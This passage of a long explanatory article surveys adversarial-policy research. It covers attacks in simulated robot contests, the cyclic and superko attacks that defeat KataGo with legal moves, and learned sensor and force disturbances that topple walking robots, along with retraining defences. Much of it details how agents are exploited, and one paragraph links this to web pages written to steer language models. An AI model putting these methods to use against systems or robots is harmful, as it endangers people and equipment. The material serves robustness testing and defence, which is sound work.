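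With only two body types, any of these differences could account for the result. The blinding test is better controlled because it removes the adversary from the runner's observations without changing the body or the rules. However, the adversary had trained against a runner that could see. A new adversary trained against the blinded runner might have learned to trip it instead.

Guo and colleagues found that limiting the adversary's influence on observations does not prevent every kind of attack. They trained adversaries both to increase their own expected reward and to reduce the victim's. Their adversary could not reliably win at Sumo Ants either, but it won or drew about 88% of games by throwing itself to the ground before any contact, which the rules counted as a draw. Blinding the victim made almost no difference, with the adversary's share of wins and draws going from 86% to 87%. Gleave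 and colleagues had changed this rule so that a robot that falls untouched loses, and under their version the victim would have won.

Czempin and Gleave ran a cleaner test of dimensionality in Simple Push, a game in which two agents move on a plane containing two landmarks. One agent, the defender, knows which landmark is the target and tries to reach it. The other, the aggressor, does not know and tries to keep the defender away. The original attack failed in this game. The researchers then let each agent send its opponent one of 50 tokens that had no effect on movement or reward at every step, and trained new victims by self-play. The attack succeeded against these victims. It also worked with 100 tokens but failed with 10.

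Here the bodies and the goal stayed the same, so the result is much stronger evidence that extra inputs create weaknesses. The best policy would ignore the tokens, but the victims evidently did not learn to do so through self-play. One limitation is that tokens are unusually easy to exploit, because an agent can switch freely from any token to any other, while physics limits how a robot's joints can move.

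The number of exposed inputs does not fully explain a victim's vulnerability. Both roles in Simple Push had the same 50-token channel, but the attack was strong only when the adversary played the defender. Czempin and Gleave suggest that the aggressor must watch the defender to infer which landmark is the target, and that an adversary can exploit this by moving deceptively. On this view, a victim's vulnerability depends on how much it relies on its opponent's behavior for information.

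Agents are also vulnerable in other games with few exposed inputs. In Laser Tag, where two agents on a small grid try to hit each other with beams, adversaries needed on average fewer than 15 million timesteps to outperform victims trained for 25 million, although some victims resisted. In RoboSumo, a wrestling simulator described in *Continuous Adaptation via Meta-Learning in Nonstationary and Competitive Environments* (2017), robots observe only 13 numbers about their opponent, 7 for the position of its body and 6 for the forces on its torso. This is fewer than in Sumo Ants, yet Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) found in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies* that self-play left RoboSumo victims more exploitable than a better training method did.

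Liu and colleagues also studied an attacker that is in control only some of the time. The attacker has partly hijacked a robot, which at each step follows the attacker's policy with probability ε and its normal policy otherwise. They proved that, for rewards between 0 and 1, the victim's expected total discounted reward changes by at most 2ε/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, this bound is 20,000ε. The maximum total is 100, so the bound is informative only if the attacker controls fewer than one step in 200.

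### Retraining the victim and attacking it again

The obvious defence is to keep training the victim against the adversary that beat it. In You Shall Not Pass, this cut the adversary's win rate to about 10%, but the runner could no longer play well against the normal blocker. Gleave and colleagues then trained a runner against a random mixture of the two. It resisted the adversary equally well, and the normal blocker won 57% of games against it, up from just under half before any retraining.

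They next repeated the attack against the retrained runners. The new adversaries won at least as often as the first one had, and they also beat the original runner. The first adversary had made the runner fall without contact, but the new ones lay flat on the ground and tripped it. Retraining seems to have removed one kind of confusion and forced the attacker to rely on physical interference.

In later work, Wu and colleagues' retrained runner won more than 95% of games against their adversary but only about 16% against a regular opponent. Guo and colleagues avoided most of this drop against regular opponents by mixing adversarial and normal games. Their runner won 93% of games against the adversary and 59% against a regular opponent, down from 60% before retraining. However, Czempin and Gleave point out that Guo and colleagues did not train a fresh adversary against the retrained runner,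 so the 93% measures resistance to an attack the runner had already met.

Czempin and Gleave trained each victim against a population of opponents that started from different random networks, to prepare it for unfamiliar attacks. In Laser Tag, a new adversary needed almost twice as many timesteps to outperform a victim trained against 80 opponents as to outperform one trained by self-play. The defence required 81 times as much training computation, and adversaries that kept training eventually won on average. In Simple Push, two opponents gave about as much protection as sixteen, perhaps because the game has only a few distinct strategies. The computation needed for the defence may therefore depend more on the number of strategies in a game than on the size of its observations.

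Liu and colleagues instead made the adversary learn much faster than the victim, so each update to the victim's policy responds to an opponent that is already close to the strongest possible. They proved that this converges on the most robust policy when the game has finitely many states and the policy stores a separate probability for every action in every state. The proof does not cover neural networks. They tested the method with networks in RoboSumo by training a new attacker against each finished victim. Attackers won less often against these victims than against victims trained by self-play or by a method in which both sides learned at the same speed.

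These defences all assume a single opponent that is trying to win. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes attacks through third parties that are neither allies nor opponents of the victim. Retraining victims against three such agents did not converge, and the victims performed worse even when there was no attack.

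## Defeating Go programs with legal moves

The robots in these contests were not especially skilled, so they might have lost simply because they played badly. Go allows a stricter test, because the best programs play far better than any human. The rules determine exactly which positions can occur, and an attacker can only place a stone or pass. Go is also a simulation without a reality gap, because a program trains on the same game that it later plays. In the notation used earlier, S and R are the same set.

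Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones of one colour that are connected along the lines form a group. A player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. The game ends when both players pass in a row, and whoever controls more of the board wins.

### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo is the strongest Go program whose code and networks are public. Its creator, David Wu, explains its design in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* (2026). A neural network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of each player's chance of winning. A search then tries promising moves and the replies to them, and uses the network to evaluate the resulting positions. Each position added to the search counts as one visit.

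When it is KataGo's turn in the position under study, the search follows the move c with the highest value of

V(c) + α · π(c) · √(N − 1) / (1 + n(c)).

Here V(c) is the average estimated chance of winning over the positions already examined after c, and π(c) is the probability the network gives to c. N is the number of positions examined so far, including the current one, n(c) is the number of those that follow c, and α is a constant. The second term favours moves that the search has rarely tried, but it is also proportional to π(c), so for a move with a probability of 1% it starts at a ninetieth of its value for a move with 90%. Search can correct the network's mistakes, but it is slow to examine moves to which the network gives a low probability, and it relies on the same network to evaluate the positions they lead to.

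KataGo learns by self-play. Its network trains to predict the moves that the search selected and the winner of each game, and this training makes the next round of search stronger. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, estimated that KataGo's strongest network of 2022 played like a weak professional without search, and that with more than 128 search visits per move it played better than any human.

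### Training against a frozen copy

Wang and colleagues trained adversaries against fixed copies of KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its internal weights. Each adversary also combined a network with search, but its network was much smaller, started from random weights, and learned only from the adversary's own moves.

The main change was that the adversary's search drew KataGo's replies from KataGo's own network. An ordinary search picks good replies for the opponent, so it rejects any trap that a good player would escape. The modified search keeps such a trap if KataGo's network is likely to miss the escape.

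The adversary started as a random network, which would lose almost every game against the full KataGo, so it first trained against an early version and moved to a stronger one whenever it won more than half its games. After it reached the strongest network, the researchers raised KataGo's search in steps to 131,072 visits per move.

Wang and colleagues also had to check that their adversary wasn't simply a better Go player, so they looked for a loop, as in rock-paper-scissors, in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats strong humans, and weak humans beat the adversary.

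### The passing attack

The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. It secured one corner and scattered stones through the rest of the board, where KataGo was far ahead. KataGo then passed, and the adversary ended the game by passing too. Under the computer scoring rules KataGo was configured to use, an empty area that borders stones of both colours counts for neither player. KataGo lost these games by an average of 86 points, although just before losing, its network predicted a win by about 134 points on average.

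Human players normally agree to remove hopeless stones before counting, and under that convention KataGo would probably have won. KataGo is therefore vulnerable to the passing attack only under scoring that counts those stones.

Wang and colleagues blocked this attack with a hand-written rule that forbids KataGo to pass while it has any legal move outside its secure territory. The adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. However, the rule can force KataGo to move when it should pass, because in some positions whichever player moves first in a corner loses stones there. Another adversary learned to set up such positions, and it beat only the patched version.

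### The cyclic attack

Repeating the training against the patched KataGo produced a different attack, which also worked on the unpatched version. Wang and colleagues describe a typical game in which KataGo played black:

1. The adversary opens with poor moves, and before move 10 KataGo's estimated chance of winning exceeds 90%.
2. At move 20, the adversary starts a small square group of white stones in one quarter of the board. By normal standards the group is dead, meaning that black can capture it eventually.
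3. Black's stones around this group join up into a closed ring.
4. From move 74, the adversary gradually surrounds the ring from outside. This takes more than 100 moves, during which KataGo could easily connect the ring to safety.
5. At move 189, white closes the last way out. The ring is now trapped between the white stones inside it and those outside, and its eventual capture reverses the result of the game.

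Someone who had played Go for a few months might have found a move that would have saved the ring. In games like this, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

A surrounded group needs two separate enclosed spaces, called eyes, to survive, because the opponent cannot fill both at once. A common rule of thumb for whether an eye is genuine is to count who holds the points diagonally next to it, but this can fail when a group loops back on itself. Wu thinks the network has learned similar shortcuts from ordinary groups and applies them wrongly to rings, which seldom appear in its training games.

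The network's internal activity supports the idea that the ring itself matters. Wang and colleagues compared positions that differed by a single stone, which completed or broke the ring. Activations were similar up to layer 25 but differed sharply in a few channels of layer 26. Later training against the attack changed the same channels.

### Win rates and the role of search

The table shows the cyclic adversary's results against the unpatched KataGo. The adversary itself used 600 visits per move throughout.

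| KataGo's visits per move | Games won by the adversary | Games played |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Training this adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, much of it to run KataGo's searches. A version trained with 7.6% of KataGo's training computation already won 94% of games against the patched program at 4,096 visits.

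More search makes KataGo more robust. A Go expert on the team examined ten games that KataGo had lost to an earlier adversary and found the last position in each game that KataGo could still have won. KataGo had used 1,600 visits and chosen a losing move in all ten positions. With 500,000 visits, it chose a winning move in eight of them.

The adversary partly compensated by setting traps that took longer to close. KataGo's last chance came an average of 6.4 moves before the capture in the earlier adversary's wins, and 8.4 moves before it in the fully trained adversary's wins against 10 million visits. The researchers also gave KataGo 1 billion visits in five positions from games it had lost with 1 million, and it still chose a losing move in every one. Even 10 million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, so search alone is not a practical defence.

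### Amateurs, other programs and human attackers

The adversary plays badly against people. A novice on the team beat it. A public version played more than 2,300 games on an online Go server and earned a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. In these games, its search still predicted KataGo's moves instead of a human's, which may have weakened it slightly. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of its opponents would have helped much, because the attack often failed even against other versions of KataGo.

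One very early version resisted the attack better than the strongest network did. That version often made unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some of these happened to save the threatened group.

Without further training, the adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Its search was again predicting the wrong opponent, so these rates understate how much the programs share the weakness. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the attack from game records and used it without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based bot that was then the strongest available on the server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a lead with which a human professional would almost never lose.

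The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, lists Sai, Golaxy and FineArt as also vulnerable to the attack. Golaxy and FineArt are closed-source, but this did not protect them from a strategy discovered on a public program. The cyclic attack is a general plan that a person can adapt as the game develops, unlike a pattern of pixel noise computed for one network.

### Training on hand-made positions

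KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of self-play games from hand-made positions based on the attack. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. This worked well against the original adversary. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that a network from May 2023 won 94.1% of games against that adversary even without search, and lost none of 50 games with 32 visits.

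Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the defended networks, which increased its total training computation by about half. The adversary still won by capturing rings, beating the May 2023 network in 47% of games at 4,096 visits and 17.5% at 100,000.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2025), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested networks that had trained on such positions for more than twice as long. A new cyclic adversary won 65% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits and, according to the team's summary *Beyond the Board*, 27% at 65,536. The developers added positions from this attack to KataGo's training in February 2024. A different adversary, which built larger, oblong rings, won 56% of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits. Because the 27% and 56% came from different adversaries, the increase does not show that the defence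 became weaker.

Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that does not use rings. Most versions of Go have a "superko" rule, which forbids any move that would recreate an earlier board position. In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones. KataGo would normally capture one stone in return and lose nothing important, but the adversary has arranged the position so that superko forbids the recapture. One of the adversary's dead groups then comes back to life. The attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network playing at 512 visits, which is well above the number needed for superhuman play. Training the adversary took 6% as much computation as training that network.

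The network receives a marker for moves that superko forbids, but it had not learned what the rule implies here. A KataGo developer commenting on *Beyond the Board* reported that the network's predictions for these positions do not change with the superko setting. The rule almost never affects the best move, and similar shapes are usually harmless in real games. The mistake becomes visible within two or three moves, so more search corrects it more easily than it corrects mistakes about rings.

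### Repeated rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues also alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The researchers then trained the adversary against the improved network.

With at least 16 visits, each network usually beat the adversary it had trained against and all earlier ones, but the ninth adversary still won 42% of games against the ninth and final network at 65,536 visits. Training that adversary took 26% of the computation used in total to train its victim. All nine adversaries captured rings, varying mainly the ring's size and position and the stones inside it, so the network evidently had not learned a general rule about rings. To a human, the differences between these variants are slight, and each is about equally easy to defend against.

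A real attacker would probably not have access to the networks from the intermediate rounds, so Tseng and colleagues trained a separate adversary against only the final network, starting from an early version of the original adversary. Trained with less than 5% of the victim's computation, it won 81% of games when the victim used 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. The original adversary had become effective at high visit counts much sooner against the undefended KataGo, but at 256 visits the new adversary learned to beat the defended network faster than the original had learned to beat the undefended one. The defence therefore made attacks require more training mainly when KataGo searched more deeply.

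Over the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as training defences against known ones. Tseng and colleagues judge that the balance currently favours attackers, because each defence stopped the attacks it had trained on but not other variants of the same idea. They suggest that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually remove this advantage.

### Changing the network

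KataGo's networks were convolutional at the time, so each layer mostly combined information from neighbouring points. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local method for judging whether a group is safe, which fails on large rings. A vision transformer can relate any two points on the board within one layer, so Tseng and colleagues trained one to play Go through self-play.

Tseng and colleagues estimate that the transformer-based program plays at the level of top humans with 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. It was still vulnerable to the cyclic attack. The original adversary, which had never encountered a transformer, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After further training against the program, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits. Convolution therefore cannot be the sole cause of the vulnerability, and Tseng and colleagues consider self-play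 a likely one.

Ju, Wu and colleagues, in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), obtained a more encouraging result with a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. They started games against the original adversary from 24 positions that already contained rings. The mixed network lost 23.91% of these games, compared with 70.44% for a purely convolutional network. The researchers did not retrain the adversary against the mixed network, and Tseng and colleagues' defences also did well until someone retrained the adversary against them.

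Ju and colleagues' experiment suggests that networks misjudge rings because rings are rare in the training games, whether humans or programs played them. Both of their networks learned from a million games between strong human players, not from self-play, yet the convolutional one still misjudged rings. It was smaller than KataGo's network, so the comparison is loose.

### KataGo in 2026

KataGo has continued to improve. Its public training run has produced more than 95 million games since November 2020, and its developers added a very strong new network in April 2026. *Transformers are here*, a notice from the online analysis service AI Sensei, reports that KataGo has also released transformer networks, which give significantly stronger analysis at about the same speed. Tseng and colleagues' experiment gives little reason to expect the new design alone to remove the weakness, but only an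 adversary trained against the new networks could settle the question.

In a podcast interview that Go Magic published in edited form in March 2026, Wu said that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it once misjudged, but called the underlying problem unsolved. Rings vary in size, in the number and size of their eyes, in how many empty points surround them, and in the groups they are fighting, and added examples cannot cover every combination. People usually grasp the idea from a few examples, but the network appears to need examples of many separate combinations.

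### Why the rules did not protect KataGo

The rules of Go exclude impossible inputs but still allow far more positions than any program can visit. The network that Wang and colleagues attacked had learned from about 57 million games, or roughly 17 billion positions at 300 moves per game. Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions. Self-play concentrates on positions that arise when both sides play well by the program's own standards, and these seldom include a ring surrounded on both sides. KataGo had also been in public use since 2019, apparently without anyone exploiting these weaknesses before a targeted search found them.

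Restricting the inputs further, to small boards, did stop one of the attacks. The cyclic adversary won only on boards of at least 12 by 12, where it managed to build its rings. This is weak evidence that smaller boards are safe, since only 11% of the adversary's training games used them. Tseng and colleagues' transformer misjudged rings even on an 11 by 11 board, and the passing attack worked on every size tested. Before the attacks, nobody knew which inputs a limit would have to exclude.

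Only one of the three reasons why simulated and real results can differ, an incomplete search for failures, applies to Go. KataGo receives the exact position, and the rules determine what each move does. A camera's image varies with light, angle and distance, and an attacker has to produce an object that still works under all these conditions. A misread image may also have no effect on what a car does, whereas capturing a ring of stones usually decides the game. Win rates against KataGo therefore cannot predict how often an attack on a camera would succeed or cause harm.

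Open text also differs from Go in its range of possible inputs. A Go player chooses from at most 361 points each turn, while someone writing a web page for a language model to read can write almost anything, so defenders have no fixed set of inputs to examine. But the cyclic adversary trained on about a million games against a copy of its victim, and the operator of a private language model may be able to detect or limit that much practice.

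## Searching a simulator for disturbances that topple a walking robot

Engineers usually train a walking robot's controller in a simulator and then copy it onto the robot, so researchers can test whether a weakness found in simulation also exists in the physical machine. Experiments on KataGo could not test this, because Go has no reality gap. In the walking-robot studies, the attacker is a program that chooses disturbances such as pushes, errors in the robot's sense of balance and sudden changes in the operator's commands.

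### What 1,000 trials without a fall establish

The usual test of a walking controller is to disturb it at random many times and count the falls. Suppose the robot falls with probability p in each trial, independently of the other trials. The probability of seeing no fall in n trials is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who see none can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p for which this probability is below 5%. Setting

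(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 trials without a fall, the failure rate is therefore probably below 0.3%, or one fall in 333 trials. Drug-safety analysts apply the same "rule of three" to side effects that never appeared in a trial, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains.

The 0.3% bound holds only for disturbances drawn the same way as those in the test, and an attacker does not choose them at random. Suppose a robot falls only if someone pushes it in the worst of four directions at each of ten successive moments. Random pushes produce that sequence about once in a million trials (4¹⁰ is 1,048,576), so 1,000 random trials would miss it 99.9% of the time. The bound would be correct, but an attacker who knew the sequence could topple the robot every time.

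### Finding failures that chance rarely produces

Random testing can miss serious failures even when there is no attacker. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) studied two simulated agents, one that kept a humanoid standing and one that drove a racing car. The search program could choose only the humanoid's starting pose or the shape of the track, from those the environment normally produces, and did not interfere once the run began. A run failed if the humanoid fell or the car hit a wall.

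The median humanoid agent failed about once in 110,000 episodes (runs from start to finish). It had trained for fewer than 300,000 episodes. Testing it for that long could still have missed the problem, because even 300,000 random episodes would have had a 6.5% chance of containing no failures.

Failures this rare give a search program very little to learn from. Uesato and colleagues therefore trained a neural network on data from weaker versions of the same agent, which failed far more often. These versions came from earlier in training or had random noise added to their actions. The network estimated f(x), the probability that the agent fails when it starts from x. The search drew 10,000 starting poses at random, ran the agent only from the one with the highest estimate, and repeated this until the agent fell. It found a failure after a median of 33 episodes, about 3,100 times fewer than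 random testing needed. For the driving agent, it needed 5 episodes, 198 times fewer.

A search that favours difficult starts exaggerates how often the agent fails, but testers can correct for this by giving each failure a smaller weight. Suppose 1% of starting poses are hard, and the agent fails from 1% of those and never from the rest, so its true failure rate is 1 in 10,000. A tester who draws hard poses half the time has made them 50 times too common, so each failure should count as 1/50. In 1,000 episodes, the tester would expect 500 hard starts and 5 failures, for an estimated failure rate of 5 × (1/50) / 1,000, or 1 in 10,000. With ordinary random starts, 1,000 episodes would most likely produce no failures.

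Uesato and colleagues drew each start with probability proportional to its normal frequency times the square root of f(x), which gives the most precise estimate if f is accurate. For the humanoid, 15,000 episodes were enough to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence, compared with 510,000 episodes of random testing. The method relies on weaker agents failing in ways similar to the final agent's. A simpler search, which retried the starts that had caused failures in training, found no failures for one humanoid agent. That agent had learned to handle those starts but still failed from others.

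### Training an attacker for a four-legged robot

In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) searched for harmful sequences of disturbances during a walk, then tried them on the physical four-legged robot ANYmal. Their attacker is a second neural network that receives the same observations as the robot's controller and chooses a disturbance at each step. The controller stays fixed, so reinforcement learning can train the attacker in the same way as the adversaries in the robot contests.

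The attacker's training maximises

E[ Σₜ γᵗ (−aliveₜ + auxₜ) ] − λ · ‖θ₁‖∞ · ‖θ₂‖∞ · …

where E is the average over many runs and γ discounts later steps. The term aliveₜ equals 1 until the robot fails, so the attacker loses a point at every step and does best by causing a fall quickly. A fall may need many well-chosen steps, and an untrained attacker would rarely cause one. The auxiliary reward auxₜ therefore pays for partial progress: tilting the body, shaking it, and forcing the motors beyond their torque limits. Without the tilting and shaking terms, the attacker took 650 training iterations to succeed instead of 240.

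Rewarding the attacker with the negative of the controller's own reward, as many attacks on simulated agents do, did not produce falls. The controller's reward depends largely on details of its walking, such as how closely it follows the commanded speed. A fall ends the run with a reward of zero, so the attacker scores higher when the robot keeps walking badly and collecting penalties.

The last part of the formula keeps the disturbances smooth. For a layer with weight matrix θᵢ, the norm ‖θᵢ‖∞ is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row, and the layer can enlarge a difference between two inputs by at most this factor. The product of these norms over all layers therefore limits how much the disturbance can change when the robot's state changes slightly. If two layers have norms of 3 and 2, a change of 0.01 in the observations can change the disturbance by at most 0.06. The constant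 λ sets the strength of this penalty. Without the penalty, the attackers' disturbances jumped back and forth between the largest permitted values, which real sensor errors seldom do.

Shi and colleagues also set limits based on their experience with robots in the field. They left the joint sensors alone, because modern ones have negligible errors. For the stronger of the two controllers they attacked, the limits were:

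| Disturbance | Largest size | What it represents |
|---|---|---|
| Changed commands | 0.5 m/s forwards or sideways, 0.5 radians per second turning | A hostile or careless operator, or faulty navigation software |
| False body orientation | 3° in each of three angles | Error in the robot's estimate of its own tilt and heading |
| Forces on the feet | 15 N | Stumbling and slipping |

Each disturbance could change by at most a tenth of its maximum per 0.02-second step, so an orientation error needed at least 0.2 seconds to grow from zero to its maximum of 3°.

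### Random pushes, human attackers and the learned attack

The first target was a simple controller that cannot see the terrain. The robot had to walk across flat ground at 0.4 metres per second while the attacker pushed its body with up to 100 N along each horizontal axis, roughly the weight of 10 kilograms. Shi and colleagues compared the learned attack with four standard random tests: a constant push, pushes that changed every two seconds, maximum-strength pushes that changed every two seconds, and a single impact lasting 0.2 seconds. The learned attack always made the robot fall, while none of the random tests did so in 1,000 trials.

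This comparison favours the learned attack in one respect. It could change the push at every step, while none of the random tests changed direction more often than every two seconds. Some of its advantage may therefore have come from changing the push more often rather than from choosing better pushes.

Human attackers were slower. Shi and colleagues invited 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to topple the same simulated robot using joysticks. The volunteers could push the body and override the commands for sideways movement and turning, and each had five minutes to try after learning the controls. Only three made the robot fall, and their average times were 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 seconds.

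For this contest, the learned attacker could act only five times a second and had no information about the joints. It still toppled the robot after 1.38 seconds on average, or about seven decisions. But it had practised extensively in simulation, while the volunteers had only a few minutes to practise. People might do much better after studying its methods, as Kellin Pelrine did with the attack on KataGo.

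### The same attack in simulation and on the robot

The second target was the controller from *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2022), by Miki, Lee and colleagues. It has a memory and uses measurements of the ground's height at 208 points. A version of it controlled walking robots for the team that won the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, an underground robot competition run by the US defence research agency. The controller rarely fails in the real world.

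For the physical test, Shi and colleagues attacked only the commands and the orientation estimate, because they could not reproduce precise forces on a real robot. With orientation errors of up to 3°, the attack toppled the robot on flat ground in simulation. The physical robot also lost its balance, and to protect the hardware, the researchers stopped the run before it fell. When they scaled the errors down to at most 2°, the robot stayed upright both in simulation and in the physical test.

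The simulation matched the physical result at both sizes, which is better evidence of the simulator's accuracy than a physical fall alone would have been. A simulator that made the robot too easy to topple might have predicted a fall at 2°, and one that made it too stable might have predicted none at 3°. But two sizes of one attack on one controller cannot establish how often a simulated fall would fail to occur on the physical robot. Shi and colleagues report the outcome at each size but no success rate over repeated physical runs. The 2° result is also limited evidence of safety, because the attack was a reduced version of the one for 3°, and an attacker trained for the smaller limit might have found another way to cause a fall.

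Shi and colleagues created the orientation errors by changing numbers in the robot's software, so the experiment does not show that an attacker could cause them from outside the robot. Sound can physically disrupt motion sensors. *Towards Robust and Secure Embodied AI* (2025) describes attacks in which sound at a sensor's resonant frequency shakes its internal parts and corrupts its readings. But producing a particular sequence of small errors in the orientation estimate would presumably be much harder than just corrupting it. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) suggests that an attacker could use a robot's video feed to work out its stride, then disturb the robot at moments when it is less stable.

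The attack used errors of a realistic size. Shi and colleagues compared the robot's estimated orientation with motion-capture measurements on flat indoor ground, with no attacker, and the error reached almost 3°. Such errors tend to grow on uneven or slippery ground.

These results do not show that ordinary sensor error will topple the robot. In simulation, no single kind of disturbance within the limits in the table made this controller fall, but any two kinds together did. Orientation errors of up to 3° caused falls only when combined with harmful commands or forces on the feet. Natural errors also do not change from moment to moment in response to the robot's balance. Shi and colleagues call the risk of such failures in operation "non-negligible", but their method does not estimate how often they would happen. Uesato and colleagues could estimate a failure rate because they knew how often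 each starting condition occurred, but nobody has comparable figures for these combinations of errors and commands.

Some of the simulated attacks depended on the terrain. On stairs, one attacker turned the robot into a vulnerable position at the edge and then made it fall. Shi and colleagues did not try this on the physical robot, for safety reasons. They also toppled a different simulated robot, whose controller repeatedly calculates the best next movements from a model of the robot's physics instead of using a neural network. Learned controllers are therefore not the only ones with such weaknesses.

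### Why domain randomisation did not prevent the falls

Domain randomisation means randomly varying a simulator's physics, images and noise during training. A policy trained with many masses, friction levels and motor delays may then work on the real robot as if it were one more variation. Aljalbout and colleagues credit the method with some of the best-known successes in robotics, including walking over rough ground and champion-level drone racing. Engineers also don't have to measure every property of the robot precisely.

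Randomised training, like random testing, may rarely include the disturbances that topple a robot. Shi and colleagues trained a walking policy with random forces of up to 100 N that changed five times a second, then trained an attacker limited to the same maximum force. The policy withstood stronger attacks than one trained without random forces, but the robot still fell. The attacker's forces were no larger than those allowed in training, so their order and timing must have caused the falls.

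The way simulators generate noise adds to the problem. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that real sensor errors are often correlated over time and depend on the robot's state, while many simulators draw a fresh error from the same bell curve at each step. Suppose an orientation estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1° at each of 25 steps. The average error has a standard deviation of only 0.2° if the errors are independent, because they partly cancel, but 1° if a single error persists for all 25 steps. A policy trained with independent errors rarely encounters estimates that are wrong in the same direction for half a second.

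Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) warn in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots* that too much randomisation can significantly worsen a policy's performance, so widening the ranges is not a complete solution.

### Retraining the controller

Shi and colleagues next retrained controllers against the learned attacks. They started with the simple controller and an attacker that could push sideways in only one direction. They then trained a new attacker that could push both ways, and it toppled the retrained robot again, mainly by pushing in the direction missing from the first round. In a related experiment, two rounds of attack and retraining made a controller more resistant to pushes from either side, although its original training had included only pushes from roughly in front or behind.

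When retraining the stronger controller, Shi and colleagues replaced random disturbances with the learned attack 5% of the time. They kept the share low because an attacker that topples the robot too often can make the controller overcautious. The retrained controller used about as much effort as before and followed commands about as well, with its average speed error changing by less than 0.01 metres per second on each of four terrains.

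The researchers then trained new attackers against the retrained controller. KataGo's defences had repeatedly failed at this step, but these attackers did not succeed, even with orientation errors of up to 5°. The physical robot also withstood their attacks while an operator applied additional disturbances. On a wet whiteboard and on a soft mattress, the robot quickly lost its balance with the original controller but recovered with the retrained one. With the retrained controller, it also walked over rough slopes, slippery ditches, sand and stony mountain paths. These physical demonstrations did not include fall rates, so they do not measure how much safer the robot became.

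It is encouraging that the new attackers failed, but the search may have missed some weaknesses. Shi and colleagues found that each attacker's training run tends to settle on one strategy, and they cannot guarantee that they will find every weakness. When they changed the auxiliary rewards, they obtained attacks that made the body hit a front leg or overloaded a knee motor. They did not attack the 208 height measurements, which they think are probably vulnerable too.

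### Later tests on legged robots

Zhang and colleagues applied a similar method to the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints. Their attacker could alter sensor readings, motor commands and joint torques, and was penalized for each step on which it acted. It mostly did nothing while the robot was on flat ground and acted as the robot began to climb stairs. The table gives the share of simulated runs that policies completed without falling. The random disturbances and the learned attack had the same maximum sizes.

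| Training of the walking policy | Random disturbances | Learned attack |
|---|---|---|
| No disturbances | 77.3% | 0% |
| Domain randomisation | 94.4% | 0% |
| Learned attacker | 97.4% | 95.7% |

The last two policies perform almost equally in the random test, but the learned attack separates them almost completely. The 95.7% should not count as a worst case, because Zhang and colleagues do not describe training a new attacker against the finished policy.

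The difference also appeared on the physical robot, without any attacks. Over 20 runs on each of five terrains, the policy trained with domain randomisation succeeded in 64 of 100 runs and the one trained against an attacker in 90. On stairs, the success rates were 45% and 85%. The policy trained with domain randomisation often tripped on thin ridges between sections of terrain, which did not appear on its map of the ground. Preparing for artificial attacks seems to have helped with ordinary obstacles, although additional training may explain some of the improvement, because training against the attacker began from an already trained policy.

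The disturbances used in training affect how a policy performs later. Zhang and colleagues trained a policy against an attacker that disturbed every step. The policy coped with disturbances, but without them it walked worse than a policy trained with domain randomisation. In *Adversarial Fine-Tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025), Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto retrained simulated legged robots to withstand motor faults. The robots were most robust when tested on the kind of fault used in retraining, so success against one kind is limited evidence about another.

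Other attacks on legged robots have been run only in simulation. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks* (2025) both trained networks to disturb a simulated ANYmal.

Several groups have tried to improve on domain randomisation without training an attacker. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) disturbs a humanoid's joints with a neural network whose weights are drawn at random for each episode. The disturbances depend on the robot's state, as many real modelling errors do, but the method does not search for the most harmful sequence. *PACE* (2026) estimates the current disturbance every 0.003 seconds so that a four-legged robot can compensate for it, and its real-world tests included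 conditions outside the randomised range. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) learns a model of the real robot's movement from a limited set of recordings, then continues training the policy inside that model.

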